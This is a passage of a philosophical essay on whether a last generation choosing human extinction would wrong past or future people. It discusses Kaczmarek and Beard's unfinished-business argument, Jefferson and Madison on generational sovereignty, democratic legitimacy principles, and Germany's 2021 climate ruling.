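In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns also raises an objection about what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She takes Kaczmarek and Beard to hold that a sacrifice is worthwhile only if its beneficiaries realise its full benefits, and she considers several ways to limit what counts as "full".

The Leningrad rice shows why this is difficult. Perhaps the staff's sacrifice had its full benefit once farmers could sow from the collection after the war. In that case, people alive today have nothing left to do for Ivanov, and human extinction would not deprive him of anything. Or perhaps the full benefit includes every meal that anyone could ever owe to those seeds. Then every generation wrongs him, because none could secure all of those meals.

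Kaczmarek and Beard answer that worthwhileness comes in degrees and that they never meant to set a threshold for it. It is always better for a sacrifice to become more worthwhile, however worthwhile it already is. Whether the living have an actual obligation depends on at least three things: how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without their help, how much they would have to give up to help, and how well the obligation fits with burdens they are inclined to take on anyway.

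This deals with the ambiguity, but it makes Liver Transplant a less useful guide, because Jeff wasted almost everything Michael gave him and Parfit's last generation wastes very little. Eight billion people live for a thousand years, thanks in part to earlier medical researchers, so they have benefited enormously from past sacrifices. A doctor who died in 1850 while testing a treatment on herself could hardly compare them to a man who drank himself to death in four months. She could say only that those sacrifices might have done even more good, and it isn't obvious that this is a complaint. If Jeff had lived happily for forty years and then skipped a check-up that would have given him two more, few people would think that he had wronged Michael.

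Kaczmarek and Beard now also think that their principle covers too little. As first stated, it applies only if the beneficiary can achieve a greater good than the one the benefactor gave up. But people sometimes give up more than anyone could gain, and it still seems wrong to squander what they gave. For example, a scientist might have died guarding samples that another research station could have replaced. The Leningrad staff lost some wild potatoes and later obtained them from elsewhere. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest replacing "a greater" good with "some" good, but warn that this may cause other complications. One is that the principle would cover many more sacrifices, including unwise ones, and so increase what the living owe.

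### Who loses the benefit

In Liver Transplant, the person who would have benefited if things had gone well is clearly Jeff, who would have lived longer. If humanity ends, the people who would have benefited never exist, so Finneron-Burns asks who is supposed to receive the benefit that makes past sacrifices more worthwhile. She considers humanity as a whole and the individual people who would come into existence with good lives.

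She thinks humanity itself could benefit only by surviving longer, and she rejects longevity as a measure of benefit. One person living alone for two billion years would keep humanity going far longer than six billion people living together for five thousand years, yet the second history seems better. Kaczmarek and Beard agree about those two histories but deny that longevity is the only thing humanity could gain. They borrow an example from Frick, in which each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next is born. Humanity survives in that world, but it has no history or traditions, and no parent knows a child.

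They have more sympathy for the other candidate, the people who would come to exist. Finneron-Burns objects that this assumes what they need to prove. Their argument is meant to persuade people who accept the No Complainants Claim, and she thinks such people would not grant that creating someone can benefit that person.

Suppose that the rice Ivanov saved would help to feed a million people over the next century. Someone who claims only that withholding existence wrongs no one can still accept that Ivanov's death would have achieved more if those people had lived. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, only Ivanov would have a complaint if those people never lived, and the living would be pursuing the future "solely for the sake of the past people".

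Kaczmarek and Beard concede that their argument begs the question against readers who think nothing can be good for a person unless it is better for her than the alternative, but they expect few people to hold this view once they see what it implies. Besides the case of the miserable child, they point to people's gratitude to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed orders during nuclear false alarms in the Cold War. Many people alive today are grateful to both men, even though they would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war and so are not better off than they would otherwise have been.

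The example is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Someone born after the Cold War might be grateful on behalf of her parents, or might admire what Petrov did. Kaczmarek and Beard mention a third possibility, that preventing the war was good without being good for anyone in particular, though they don't find it appealing. Still, their reply means the argument doesn't have to assume that anyone has a claim to be born. It does have to assume that a good life is good for the person who lives it, which most people believe.

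### Work that nobody has finished

Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* shares its name with Kaczmarek and Beard's principle but defends a different idea. It builds on Jonathan Bennett's thought that early extinction would leave important business undone. In 1978 Bennett wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", but he regarded this as a personal preference rather than a principle others ought to accept. Knutzen asks whether unfinished business could give everyone a reason to want humanity to continue.

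Knutzen thinks early extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off valuable projects that have a goal people can get closer to reaching. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so it makes sense to ask whether people will finish it, or at least get further. Art does not seem to have a goal of this kind. Picasso is supposed to have said, after visiting the Lascaux cave, that "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years". People may have good reason to go on making art even though there is nothing for them to complete.

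Knutzen thinks a discovery such as a unified theory of physical forces would be meaningful even if it left future people no happier, and that people could reasonably prefer a future that contained it to one with more total wellbeing. He also thinks that justice and the relief of hunger, though often more urgent than science, are reasons to treat whatever people exist well, but give no reason to keep humanity going. By that standard, the botanical knowledge in the Leningrad collection could count in favour of humanity's survival, but the prospect of feeding later generations from the collection could not.

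Knutzen compares humanity's projects to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the win although they never see the finish. Extinction would deprive the dead of their share, but he is sceptical of arguments from duties to the past and thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about one's own contribution. The loss he describes if science stopped tomorrow would be just as great even if no scientist had ever sacrificed anything. He also doesn't think it matters which people finish the work, though whether they have to be human is a separate question.

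His argument therefore doesn't identify anyone whom extinction would wrong, and someone who accepts the No Complainants Claim can agree with all of it.

### Burke's partnership

Edmund Burke's account of society has more to do with who is entitled to decide. In 1790, he called society a partnership among the living, the dead and those not yet born. Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, defends a version of this idea without Burke's reverence for tradition. He contrasts a joint medical practice, which the doctors will end once it stops serving their purposes, with a marriage, in which the couple have purposes such as companionship or raising children but also want the marriage itself to last. Dees thinks society resembles the marriage, and that the living have only temporary control of it.

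If the dead, the living and the unborn are partners, a unanimous vote by the living to end humanity is a decision by one of three partners to dissolve the partnership. The objection would then be that the living have no right to decide this alone, even if they had excellent reasons and wasted nobody's sacrifice.

It is less clear that the partnership extends to all of humanity. Dees limits it, at least for now, to societies no larger than nations, and he says that Americans today do not belong to the same society as the people who lived in America in 1450. Thompson, in *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity*, also has nations in mind. She describes a political society as one whose generations have obligations and entitlements towards each other, such as a duty to honour agreements that earlier governments made. Extinction would end every such society at once, so the dead of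 each nation might object as members of that nation, but not as members of a partnership that includes all of humanity.

Dees also gives the dead a modest role. The living should take a morally sound tradition into account and think carefully before they abandon it, but they may then decide that other interests matter more. Applied to the survival of society itself, this would require the living to consider the interests of the dead but allow them to override those interests. Someone alive would have to represent the dead, and Dees points out that this person would have a conflict of interest, because she belongs to the generation whose conduct is in question.

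### Whether the dead have anything to lose

Both Burke's partnership and Kaczmarek and Beard's argument require that the dead matter morally. Thomas Paine, replying to Burke in 1791, called the dead and the unborn "nonentities" and asked what obligation could possibly exist between them.

Dees answers with ordinary examples. A family seems to harm a grandmother's interests if it buries her in her parents' crypt when she had asked to lie beside her husband of 55 years. Someone who spreads lies about a politician after his death seems to harm the politician's interests too. David Hume asked Adam Smith to publish his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, and Smith failed to do so. Dees explains these judgements with what Thompson calls life-transcending interests, which concern things that happen outside a person's lifespan. He admits that not everyone accepts such interests.

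In each of his examples, the dead person wanted something and did not get it. Ivanov partly fits this pattern, because his colleagues would have defeated the purpose for which he starved if they had eaten the rice the day after he died. We don't know whether he also wanted humanity to last another hundred thousand years.

Kaczmarek and Beard don't need Ivanov to have wanted that, since they hold that the wrong lies in ignoring reasons rather than defying wishes. But this makes it harder to see why the wrong is done to him. If his wishes are irrelevant, the remaining objection is that the living have let something valuable go to waste, and a person could object to that without mentioning Ivanov. The argument needs him to be the injured party, because without an injured party it doesn't answer the No Complainants Claim.

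### Bad causes and unwilling ancestors

People have also died for terrible things. Dees's ancestor Thomas Jones was a wheelwright in the 35th Texas Cavalry, supporting an army that fought to preserve slavery. Many Confederate soldiers believed they were giving their lives for a noble ideal and their country's future. Dees thinks they wasted their lives, and that their descendants have no reason to carry on any tradition that comes from their cause.

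The Unfinished Business Account is consistent with this. It applies only if the person who made the sacrifice reasonably judged that it would enable a greater good, and a slave society is not a good at all. If sincere belief were enough, the account would also cover the soldiers' sacrifices. The requirement of reasonable judgment also leaves some doubt about everyone else's sacrifices, since Dees thinks the soldiers' confidence should make people wonder which of their own cherished projects are just as mistaken. Someone who believed that human life was mostly suffering would consider every sacrifice for the survival of the species mistaken in this way. The argument could persuade her only if she already accepted that the future would be good.

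Many other ancestors did not choose to make a great sacrifice for posterity, so the account gives them no claim. Dees doesn't know whether Jones volunteered or the army conscripted him. Enslaved people produced a good deal of the wealth that later generations inherited, but their owners forced them to do it. Most farmers and builders were working to support their own families. The argument still stands, since it needs only some ancestors who qualify, but it oddly gives the victims of slavery no complaint, although they lost more than most volunteers. Knutzen thinks past injustice gives later people reasons to remember and make amends, but not reasons to keep the species going.

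The requirement that a sacrifice go beyond duty has another awkward result. Dees thinks that the generation who fought the Second World War had an obligation to do so, given the stakes. If he is right, a soldier who died on a Normandy beach was doing his duty, and the Unfinished Business Account does not cover him. It would cover a comrade who went without having a duty to. Few people would say that only one of them has a complaint if later generations squander the peace. Kaczmarek and Beard could widen the principle to include sacrifices made out of duty, but they would then have to explain why doing one's duty places obligations on other people.

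The Leningrad staff are somewhere in between. A July 1941 order required everyone at the institute to work for the needs of the city or face prosecution under wartime law. Guarding the seeds was also part of their job. Starving to protect them was surely more than any job could require, but some of those who died may have felt they had little choice.

### Debts that nobody agreed to

Even a willing and admirable gift can be unwelcome. Suppose a stranger pays off a woman's mortgage without asking her, at ruinous cost to himself, because he hopes a large family will live in the house. She is glad of the money but doesn't want children. Most people would say she owes him thanks, and perhaps some care for the house, but not a family. She could at least have tried to return the money, but people alive today can't give back the eradication of smallpox, so they are in a weaker position than she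 is.

Dees accepts that the generations never consented to Burke's partnership, so he thinks "contract" is a misleading word for it. In his view, the obligations have authority only because they generally advance the interests of each party and of all the parties together. He adds a rule of reciprocity, under which no generation should impose an obligation on another that it would not be willing to fulfil itself. A generation that expects its successors to have children for its sake would therefore have to be willing to have them for the sake of its predecessors.

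Requiring reciprocity stops hypocrites from placing obligations on later people, but it doesn't stop zealots from doing so. Kaczmarek and Beard think that the prospect of a wonderful future can inspire people to make sacrifices for it, and that extinction would then wrong those people. So anyone who wants humanity to survive can give the living a new reason to keep it going by making a large sacrifice for that purpose. Suppose everyone in a last generation is content to have no children, except for a thousand enthusiasts who ruin their health building shelters for descendants nobody else intends to have. The enthusiasts would then be wronged as well as disappointed. It seems strange that they could strengthen their case by making sacrifices the others never asked for. The limits on how much a sacrifice can oblige others to do would reduce the obligation, but on this account the others would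 still wrong the enthusiasts by not going along with them.

### Weighing the past against the present

People alive today have their own needs, and past effort is often a poor reason to spend more. A company that has put ten million pounds into a failing factory should ignore that money when it decides whether to put in another million, since the ten million is gone whatever it decides. Dees warns later generations against the sunk-cost fallacy, which is to continue a project because of what has already been spent on it. They have some reason not to waste what their predecessors put into a project such as space exploration, but only while the project is still promising.

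Kaczmarek and Beard could say that the factory is different because the company is deciding about its own losses. A son who throws away his mother's savings can't excuse himself by pointing out that she will never get them back. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much the living should give up for the dead. Dees considers even the obligation to follow traditions weak, because a stronger one would leave people living under "the dead hand of history".

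Much therefore depends on what living people are ready to do, which is also one of the three things that Kaczmarek and Beard say determine the strength of the obligation. In *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation* (2020), Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin studied whether thinking about past sacrifices makes people feel that they owe more to future generations, and whether it makes them more willing to pay for action on climate change.

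They ran five online experiments with more than 1,500 people in the United States, according to Dolan (2020), in *Reflecting on past generations’ sacrifices doesn’t appear to make people more willing*. Some participants wrote about the sacrifices of past generations. Others, as a control, wrote about past fashions or musical tastes. BPS Research Digest's *Thinking about past generations could help us tackle climate change* (2019) gives details of three of the experiments:

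- In one with 200 participants, those who wrote about sacrifice reported more gratitude to past generations and more obligation to future ones, on scales from 1 to 7. They did not rate environmental issues as any more important.
- In another, participants also said whether they would give money or pay more tax to help with environmental problems. Thinking about sacrifice increased gratitude but had no significant effect on willingness to pay.
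- In a third, participants thought specifically about sacrifices during the Second World War. They felt more grateful, and they were more inclined to call their own generation unworthy, but their sense of obligation to future generations did not rise significantly.

Watkins told Dolan that the effects on gratitude and obligation across the studies were "big and robust", but that the effect on willingness to make sacrifices for the environment was "very small and somewhat inconsistent". "Robust" seems a little strong for obligation, given the wartime result. Watkins also noted that the participants were not a representative sample.

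Watkins and Goodwin asked about obligations to future people, whereas Kaczmarek and Beard argue for an obligation to past people. Someone can feel that she ought to pass on what she has received without thinking that failing to would wrong her ancestors. Even a strong feeling of owing our ancestors something would not show that we do owe them.

The results on willingness to pay are more of a problem for the argument. Kaczmarek and Beard say that an obligation to the past is stronger when it fits burdens that people are already disposed to accept. This is questionable, since it seems to let people weaken an obligation by being selfish. But if they keep this claim, they have to account for the finding that remembering the sacrifices of the dead hardly makes people more willing to pay a higher tax. Remembering those sacrifices is therefore unlikely to persuade many people to turn down nine hundred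 years of life.

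## Jefferson's letter of 1789 and the authority of one generation over the next

Thomas Jefferson denied that the dead have any claim on the living, which implies that people alive today do not owe their ancestors a future. On 6 September 1789, near the end of his time as American minister in Paris, he wrote to James Madison about "whether one generation of men has a right to bind another". The *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* starts from the premise, which he considered self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no powers or rights over it.

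Jefferson thought nobody had asked before what entitles one generation to decide for the next, but his premise, that the earth belongs to the living, was familiar. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls it a cliché by Jefferson's day, because natural law writers had insisted on something similar since at least the seventeenth century. Jefferson used it to work out how long a debt or a law may last. He did not consider whether a generation could choose to be the last, but his question applies to that choice too.

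### How long a law may last

Jefferson began with private debts. When a landowner dies, he argued, the land goes back to society, whose laws decide whether the owner's children or creditors receive it. The owner has no natural right to burden the land with debts after his death. If he had, he could spend the produce of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of a whole society, because its rights can be no more than "the sum of the rights of individuals".

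To work out how long a society's commitments may last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die at 55. At 21 they may take on a 34-year debt, but at 54 only a one-year debt. Real people are born and die every day, so he proposed that a commitment should end when most of the adults alive at its start have died.

He estimated this term from a table in which the French naturalist Buffon had recorded the ages of 23,994 people at death. A society with that many births a year, and the same pattern of deaths, would have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. Because the number of adults in this society stays constant, adults who had no part in a decision would begin to outnumber those who did at that same point. Under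 the rule, someone born the day after a law passed would turn 21 two years after it lapsed, so no adult would live under a law older than she was unless people renewed it.

Jefferson applied the limit to debts first. He imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the entire rent of France. He argued that the French of 1789 would not have to hand their country over to the Genoese, because their right to the soil came from nature and not from their predecessors. He then extended the limit to constitutions and ordinary laws, which he said expire after 19 years. Anyone who enforces them for longer, in his view, does so by "force and not of right".

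Jefferson expected the objection that later people can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that this would be enough only if the majority could always get its way. In practice, representation is unequal, factions take over public bodies, bribery corrupts them, and a bad law can outlast the people who wanted it. A law that lapses unless people renew it is easier to control than one that stays until they repeal it.

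Thomas Paine took a similar position against Burke, attacking "the manuscript assumed authority of the dead". Political theorists now call the underlying idea generational sovereignty, meaning that each generation is entitled to choose the rules it lives under.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied from New York on 4 February 1790, a few days after the letter reached him (*James Madison to Jefferson*). Several of his objections were practical. He asked whether a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and whether regular revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist (reprinted in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2025). He also warned that if laws expired, property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily at anything (published by University of Chicago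 Press).

He also challenged Jefferson's premise. If the earth is nature's gift to the living, he argued, they have a title to it only in its natural state. But they also inherit improvements such as drained fields, roads and harbours. The Constitutional Law Foundation's *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his claim that "the improvements made by the dead form a charge against the living." He thought people who accept the improvements can meet this charge only by carrying out the wishes that the dead attached to them.

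Madison's charge resembles the debt to ancestors that Kaczmarek and Beard describe, but it depends on what the living receive, not on how much the dead gave up. Even an engineer who enjoyed every day he spent building a harbour could impose it on the people who later use the harbour. If he had wanted the harbour to serve his country for ever, a generation that chose extinction would be enjoying his work while ignoring his wishes. But if the charge required people to follow such wishes, any builder could oblige them to go on having children for ever, which is the kind of power over the living that Jefferson wanted to deny the dead. Paine drew a different lesson from the distinction between land and improvements. He thought a landowner owned only the value of the improvements and owed the community rent for the land.

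Madison relied on tacit assent to explain why old laws still bind. He thought people can accept established laws without saying so, and that others may infer their assent "where no positive dissent appears". This is plausible for an adult who has lived under a constitution for years and could have campaigned against it. It can't justify a decision to end humanity, or to gamble with its survival, on behalf of people not yet conceived, because silence is evidence of assent only when the person could have objected.

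### A right to use without a right to destroy

In Roman law, a usufruct was a right to use someone else's property and take what it produced, without destroying the property. The right ended when the holder died, if not earlier. A widow with the usufruct of an orchard could eat or sell the apples, but she could not cut down the trees for timber, because the orchard would go back to its owner after her death.

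If people hold the earth on these terms, they may live off it but not ruin it. A war that left the soil barren for centuries would clearly break the terms, but it is harder to show that dying out would. Parfit's last generation could leave the forests and rivers in better condition than it found them. The widow must keep the orchard fit for whoever takes it next, but she has no duty to make sure that someone does.

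The comparison may even weaken the case for preserving humanity. The widow must spare the orchard's trees for the sake of the owner, who is always there to take it after her. Jefferson's earth has no owner apart from society, which consists of the living and then of whoever replaces them. If the duty to preserve the earth is owed to its next users, and there are none, the last generation could fell every tree without wronging anyone. Other animals might still have a claim, but Jefferson's argument doesn't give them one.

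Jefferson also wrote in the letter that the living are "masters too of their own persons", which supports each person's right not to have children. His claim that a society has no more rights than its members have between them limits what a majority may do. No individual has a right to kill her neighbours, so a society can't acquire that right by voting, and a government that risked everyone's life without their agreement would need some other source of authority. But the claim doesn't settle whether a unanimous generation may die out, because a society might have fewer rights than its members have between them.

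### Who should have a say

Modern writers on whether a decision is legitimate often ask who should have taken part in it. A vote alone can't settle that. If people let children vote on whether children should vote, for example, they have already decided that children should. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, compares the two main answers, the all-affected and all-subjected principles.

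The all-affected and all-subjected principles can give different results at a border. In 2021 Belgium held a cross-border consultation on postponing the closure of two nuclear reactors at Doel. The all-affected principle would give people in the Netherlands a say because an accident at Doel could harm them, but the all-subjected principle would not, because they are not subject to Belgian law. Gosseries points out that Belgium could still have strict duties of justice towards people who have no right to take part in its decisions.

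Future people seem to be in much the same position as the Dutch. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, thinks the all-affected principle plainly covers future people, because they will have to live with today's nuclear waste and laws. The economist Geoffrey Brennan replies that each generation has done better than the last for about three centuries, so there is little to worry about. Rose answers that a kindly dictator who makes his subjects rich still rules them without their consent. Rose also doubts that the trend is reliable, since Germans born just after 1933 were not better off for their elders' decisions.

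Rose describes two versions of the principle, which define "affected" differently. In the legal version, a decision affects the people whose rights and duties it defines, so this version is much the same as the all-subjected principle. In the causal version, which the political theorist Robert Goodin defends, a decision affects anyone whose welfare or opportunities it changes.

The causal version has trouble with the non-identity problem. If affecting someone means making her better or worse off than she would have been, choosing Depletion doesn't affect Dana, because she would not have existed under Savings, so she has no claim to a say in the choice. Rose takes a wider view, counting people's existence and identity among the things that depend on earlier decisions. On this reading, the choice affects Dana a great deal, because she owes her existence to it.

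### Whether anyone can rule the future

The all-subjected principle applies to future people only if it is possible to rule them. Gosseries argues that it isn't, at least for people whose lives never overlap with their rulers'. Ruling requires both prescribing rules and enforcing them, and he thinks enforcement is the problem.

Jefferson compares generations with countries. French criminal law covers some acts that French citizens commit abroad, and France can enforce it without sending police there, because the offender may come home or may own a house in France that the authorities can seize. Generations that never meet have no such means of enforcement. If someone breaks a law in 2115, the people who passed it won't be alive to punish her. They might leave behind goods that she will want to use, but they can't take those goods away as punishment for something she hasn't done yet.

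Gosseries imagines that an Armenian law in force in 2021 requires special commemorations of the Armenian genocide in 2115 and 2215. In 2114, Armenians decide to abolish the duty. The people of 2021 might, in a sense, still be claiming that their law applies, but none of them would be left to act on the claim. Gosseries concludes that a generation cannot govern people it will never meet, although it can leave them rules.

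He quotes the political theorist Ludvig Beckman, who made the same point in 2013: "Only the future can enforce the law on the future." Beckman argues that later people can change any law they inherit, so if they leave it alone, they presumably want to keep it. This is close to Madison's idea of tacit assent, and Jefferson's reply to the argument from repeal applies to both. People may leave a law in place because a minority can block any change, or because changing it would be too burdensome.

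Rose objects that generations overlap. Someone born the day after a parliament passes a law will live under it for years before people born since then become the majority. On Buffon's figures, this would take 24 years and 8 months, the time it takes for half of all the people alive on a given day to die. Until then, those born later need older people's votes to change the law. This is a good reply to Beckman, but it covers only the first few decades and doesn't help people who will live in five hundred years.

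Gosseries also allows that a generation can sometimes enforce a rule in advance by depriving later people of the means to break it. For instance, a generation that banned mining in a remote region could destroy every map of the deposits. He thinks calling this enforcement stretches the word "quite a bit".

### Rule through intermediaries

A rival account, the Mediated Subjection View, holds that the dead can rule the living through intermediaries. Its defenders begin with cases outside the law, such as the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Latham Sholes introduced in the 1870s. It is now so widespread that switching to a better layout would cost too much. Sholes still influences millions of typists, but he doesn't rule them, because he never ordered them to do anything.

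Patty, by contrast, works for a large company whose senior managers have forbidden staff to use the bathroom outside scheduled breaks. Her line manager gives her the order and enforces it. She is directly subject to him and, through him, to the senior managers.

According to the Mediated Subjection View, the dead can rule later people in the same way if three conditions hold:

1. Earlier people tried to guide the conduct of later people by means of legal rules.
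2. Later officials, such as judges, treat those rules as reasons for acting and follow them.
3. Those officials have the power to make others comply, by force if necessary.

The United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, seems to meet all three. The founders meant it to last and made it hard to amend. Supreme Court justices often ask what the founders intended, and the government enforces their rulings. The founders are like the senior managers, and the justices are like the line managers.

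Defenders of a past generation's authority accept that the living could all stop obeying an old constitution at once. But a company's line managers could also all refuse to pass on orders, and senior managers still have authority in the meantime. Refusal would also disrupt the other laws, contracts and institutions that people have built around the constitution. A police officer has to be present to make an arrest, but someone else may have decided long ago what counts as a crime and what powers the police have.

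One difference is that senior managers can dismiss a disobedient line manager, while a dead framer such as James Madison can't dismiss a judge. Defenders reply that the executor of a will also acts for a dead person who can't dismiss her. They also treat subjection to the dead as a matter of degree. It is strong where a constitution is hard to amend and judges follow its framers' intentions, weaker where people can easily amend it, and absent after a revolution.

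The two sides agree about most of the facts. The living can abandon old rules, though doing so usually burdens them, and the dead can't punish them for it. The two sides disagree about whether to call this being ruled by the dead. The label matters because, under the all-subjected principle, people today should have had a say in 1787 if the founders rule them now. The founders couldn't have given them one, but Gosseries doesn't think this would excuse the founders, since a decision can fall short of full legitimacy even if nobody could have done better.

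### A decision that nobody can repeal

Extinction removes the feature of ordinary laws that reassures Beckman. If humanity ended in 2100, there would be no Armenians in 2114 to abolish the commemoration, or to reverse anything else. Jefferson's 19-year limit would be no use either, because it works by handing a decision over to new people. This suggests an argument from irreversibility:

1. People may make lasting decisions for their successors only if those successors can later undo them.
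2. Nobody can undo human extinction.
3. Therefore, no generation may choose extinction for its successors.

The argument about "successors" is difficult to apply if everyone stops having children today, because there will be no successors to lose the power to repeal the decision. The Mediated Subjection View doesn't solve this problem, since it requires later officials who carry out the rules and later people who obey them. Under the all-subjected principle, nobody outside the present population has a claim to a say in the decision, because nobody else is subject to it. The same is true under the all-affected principle, unless someone can be affected by never existing.

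Gosseries finds this kind of result hard to accept. He asks why democratic legitimacy should matter for laws about the colour of future ice cream but not for a decision about whether humanity survives. He also points out that destroying an island keeps people off it more effectively than a law against landing there. Both examples count against the all-subjected principle because they show that being ruled by a decision is a poor guide to how much it matters. The island is the easier case, though, because people exist who might have wanted to go there. He thinks that if future people could take some part in decisions on the scale of human survival, they should, but they can't.

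Extending the all-affected principle further than Gosseries does leads to a stranger result. Suppose the living must choose between continuing humanity and ending it, and that Rose is right that bringing people into existence affects them. Choosing to continue would then affect billions of later people who had no say, while choosing to end humanity would affect only the living, who can all vote. The principle therefore seems to count against continuing humanity but not against ending it. It is surely flawed as a test of legitimacy if humanity can pass it only by dying out.

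Giving a say to everyone whom any available option would affect is a natural repair, but it includes too many people. It would count later people, because they would exist if the vote went one way. It would also give both Dana and Sam a say in the choice between Depletion and Savings, although they can never both exist and each would presumably want the policy that leads to their own birth. A couple deciding whether to have a child would have to take account of every child they could conceive. If those possible children had a right to take part, the couple would have no authority to decide by themselves, which hardly anyone believes.

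The argument from irreversibility is much stronger when extinction is slow. Suppose a parliament votes to release a substance that will make everyone infertile in forty years, and nothing can stop it once it is out. A girl born a year after the vote will be 39 when it takes effect. She will have the same legal right as anyone else to repeal the decision, but repeal will achieve nothing. On Jefferson's reckoning, people who had no vote will be a majority of adults well before the fortieth year. They will all be affected, and those who wanted children will have lost something their parents had. Their complaint is like the one Germany's Constitutional Court accepted in 2021, when it held that weak limits on emissions before 2030 threatened people's freedom afterwards.

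If the vote changed when her parents had children, the girl might owe her existence to it, and on the strong person-affecting view it would then have done her no harm. But her complaint is that other people settled the most important question of her life before she was born and left her no way to reopen it. That complaint is about authority and doesn't obviously depend on her being worse off than she would have been.

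Children already alive at the time of the vote have an even better case, as they do in Parfit's example. Adults may also have a complaint. Someone who votes for an ordinary law at 25 can campaign against it at 40, but if she votes for something irreversible, she binds her later self as firmly as anyone else, and those who voted against it have no second chance to win.

So even if future people have no right to take part in decisions about the future, the living do. Gosseries concludes that these decisions must still be democratically legitimate among people now alive, and that the living also have duties of justice and morality towards later people. He notes that later people can't enforce those duties, so the living would have to enforce them on themselves.

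### A people that spans generations

Much of the trouble comes from treating each generation as a separate body with its own rights. Pellegrino (2025), in *Sovereignty Across Generations*, contrasts two views. On the serial view, which he traces to Condorcet, Jefferson and Paine, each generation has full power to remake the constitution. On the sequential view, which Alessandro Ferrara defends, past, present and future citizens jointly author one constitution. On this view, living voters are only part of the people, and they may not change the constitution in ways that other generations couldn't reasonably accept.

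Ferrara worries that a generation with unlimited power could take away its successors' rights for its own benefit. A decision to have no successors at all looks like an extreme case. It seems to fail his test, because he presumes that future citizens want the same political freedom that earlier ones had. The stated aim of securing liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity" in the preamble to the United States Constitution suggests that the founders would have rejected such a decision too.

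Pellegrino objects that Ferrara unfairly privileges founders, who may start from nothing while everyone after them must respect what they started. He would let every generation make a new constitution, as long as it respects the freedom of later generations. This is fairer, but it gives less protection against extinction. People could no longer appeal to the founders' wishes to rule out extinction, and a generation with no successors would have no later generation whose freedom it had to respect.

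Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, argues that generations have no sovereignty. People are born continuously, so any line between one generation and the next is arbitrary. Generations also have no parliaments or procedures for making decisions, and they don't think of themselves as political communities. He argues that the right of self-determination belongs to a people, a political community such as a nation that lasts through many generations.

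He argues that this right carries a duty. A people that claims the right to govern itself is committed to valuing self-government, and it can't govern itself for long on land that no longer supports life. It therefore has a duty to itself to keep its territory's ecosystems healthy enough for self-government to continue. He builds on the work of Indigenous scholars such as Patricia Monture-Angus, who described sovereignty over land as a "right to be responsible" for it.

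Kwan's account avoids the non-identity problem because the people, as a group, already exists. Depletion changes who will be French in 400 years, but France exists now and can suffer from it. A critic might reply that nothing can harm a group without harming some of its members, so the non-identity problem still applies. Kwan answers that we can explain a group's interests by reference to its members without knowing who those members will be. A football club, for example, has an interest in keeping its ground for future players whom nobody can yet name.

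So there may be a complainant, despite the No Complainants Claim. If a people exists today and can be wronged, a choice that ends it might wrong it even when nobody else is left to object. But the people also makes that choice itself, at least if its members decide together through their usual procedures. This raises the question of whether a people can release itself from a duty it owes only to itself, as a person can release a friend from a promise.

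Kwan thinks that a people can't permanently give up its right to govern itself while it continues to exist, because its future members would have had no say. For similar reasons, some theorists hold that a people may set up a monarchy only if later citizens can vote to end it. But Kwan accepts that a people may dissolve itself, because it will then have no future members to exclude. It must keep its land in good enough condition to govern itself until the final day, but it may use up everything by then. For example, a people whose territory will not support a decent life after the present generation may set a date for its own end and live on what remains, as long as it doesn't destroy the rest for no reason.

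The people's duty to itself, as Kwan describes it, is therefore to look after what self-government needs, not to go on existing. Like the all-affected principle, it doesn't apply when there are no later people to leave out. Kwan also says that a dissolution must be morally permissible, but he doesn't derive the standard for that from this duty. Anyone who thinks a unanimous extinction would be wrong needs a reason other than this duty or the all-affected principle.

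The dissolutions he has in mind are also much less final than extinction. When Czechoslovakia dissolved at the end of 1992, its citizens became Czechs and Slovaks and went on having children. Kwan says that a people that gives up its territory may owe it to the next inhabitants to leave the land fit to live in and govern. If every people dissolved at once by having no more children, there would be no next inhabitants and so no such duty. A people's right to dissolve itself while other peoples carry on is therefore weak evidence that all of them together may do the same.

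## Courts and public officials that act for future generations

Gosseries concluded that living people would have to enforce their duties to later people on themselves. In practice, some of them would have to enforce those duties on the rest, and a few governments have given part of that job to judges or special officials. The main example is the *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether a climate law left too much of the burden to later years.

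### The German climate order

The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, and set yearly limits until then. It left the government to set the limits for later years by ordinance in 2025. Forty-five people and two environmental associations challenged the Act in four complaints. Ten of the people were German children, nine lived on German islands or near the coast, and fifteen lived in Bangladesh or Nepal.

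They argued first that the state had failed to protect their lives, health and property from climate change. The court agreed that the state has this duty, and that it must guard against environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". But parliament has wide discretion over how to meet the duty. For now, it was enough to aim for warming well below 2°C, and preferably 1.5°C, and to adapt to the effects with measures such as flood defences.

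The complainants succeeded with an argument about their freedom after 2030. Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the environment that people depend on, for later generations as well as living ones, so the state may not let warming continue indefinitely. Nearly everything people do releases carbon dioxide, directly or indirectly, and nobody yet knows how to remove it from the atmosphere on a large scale. Therefore, the more Germany emits now, the sooner and more severely it will have to restrict what people do.

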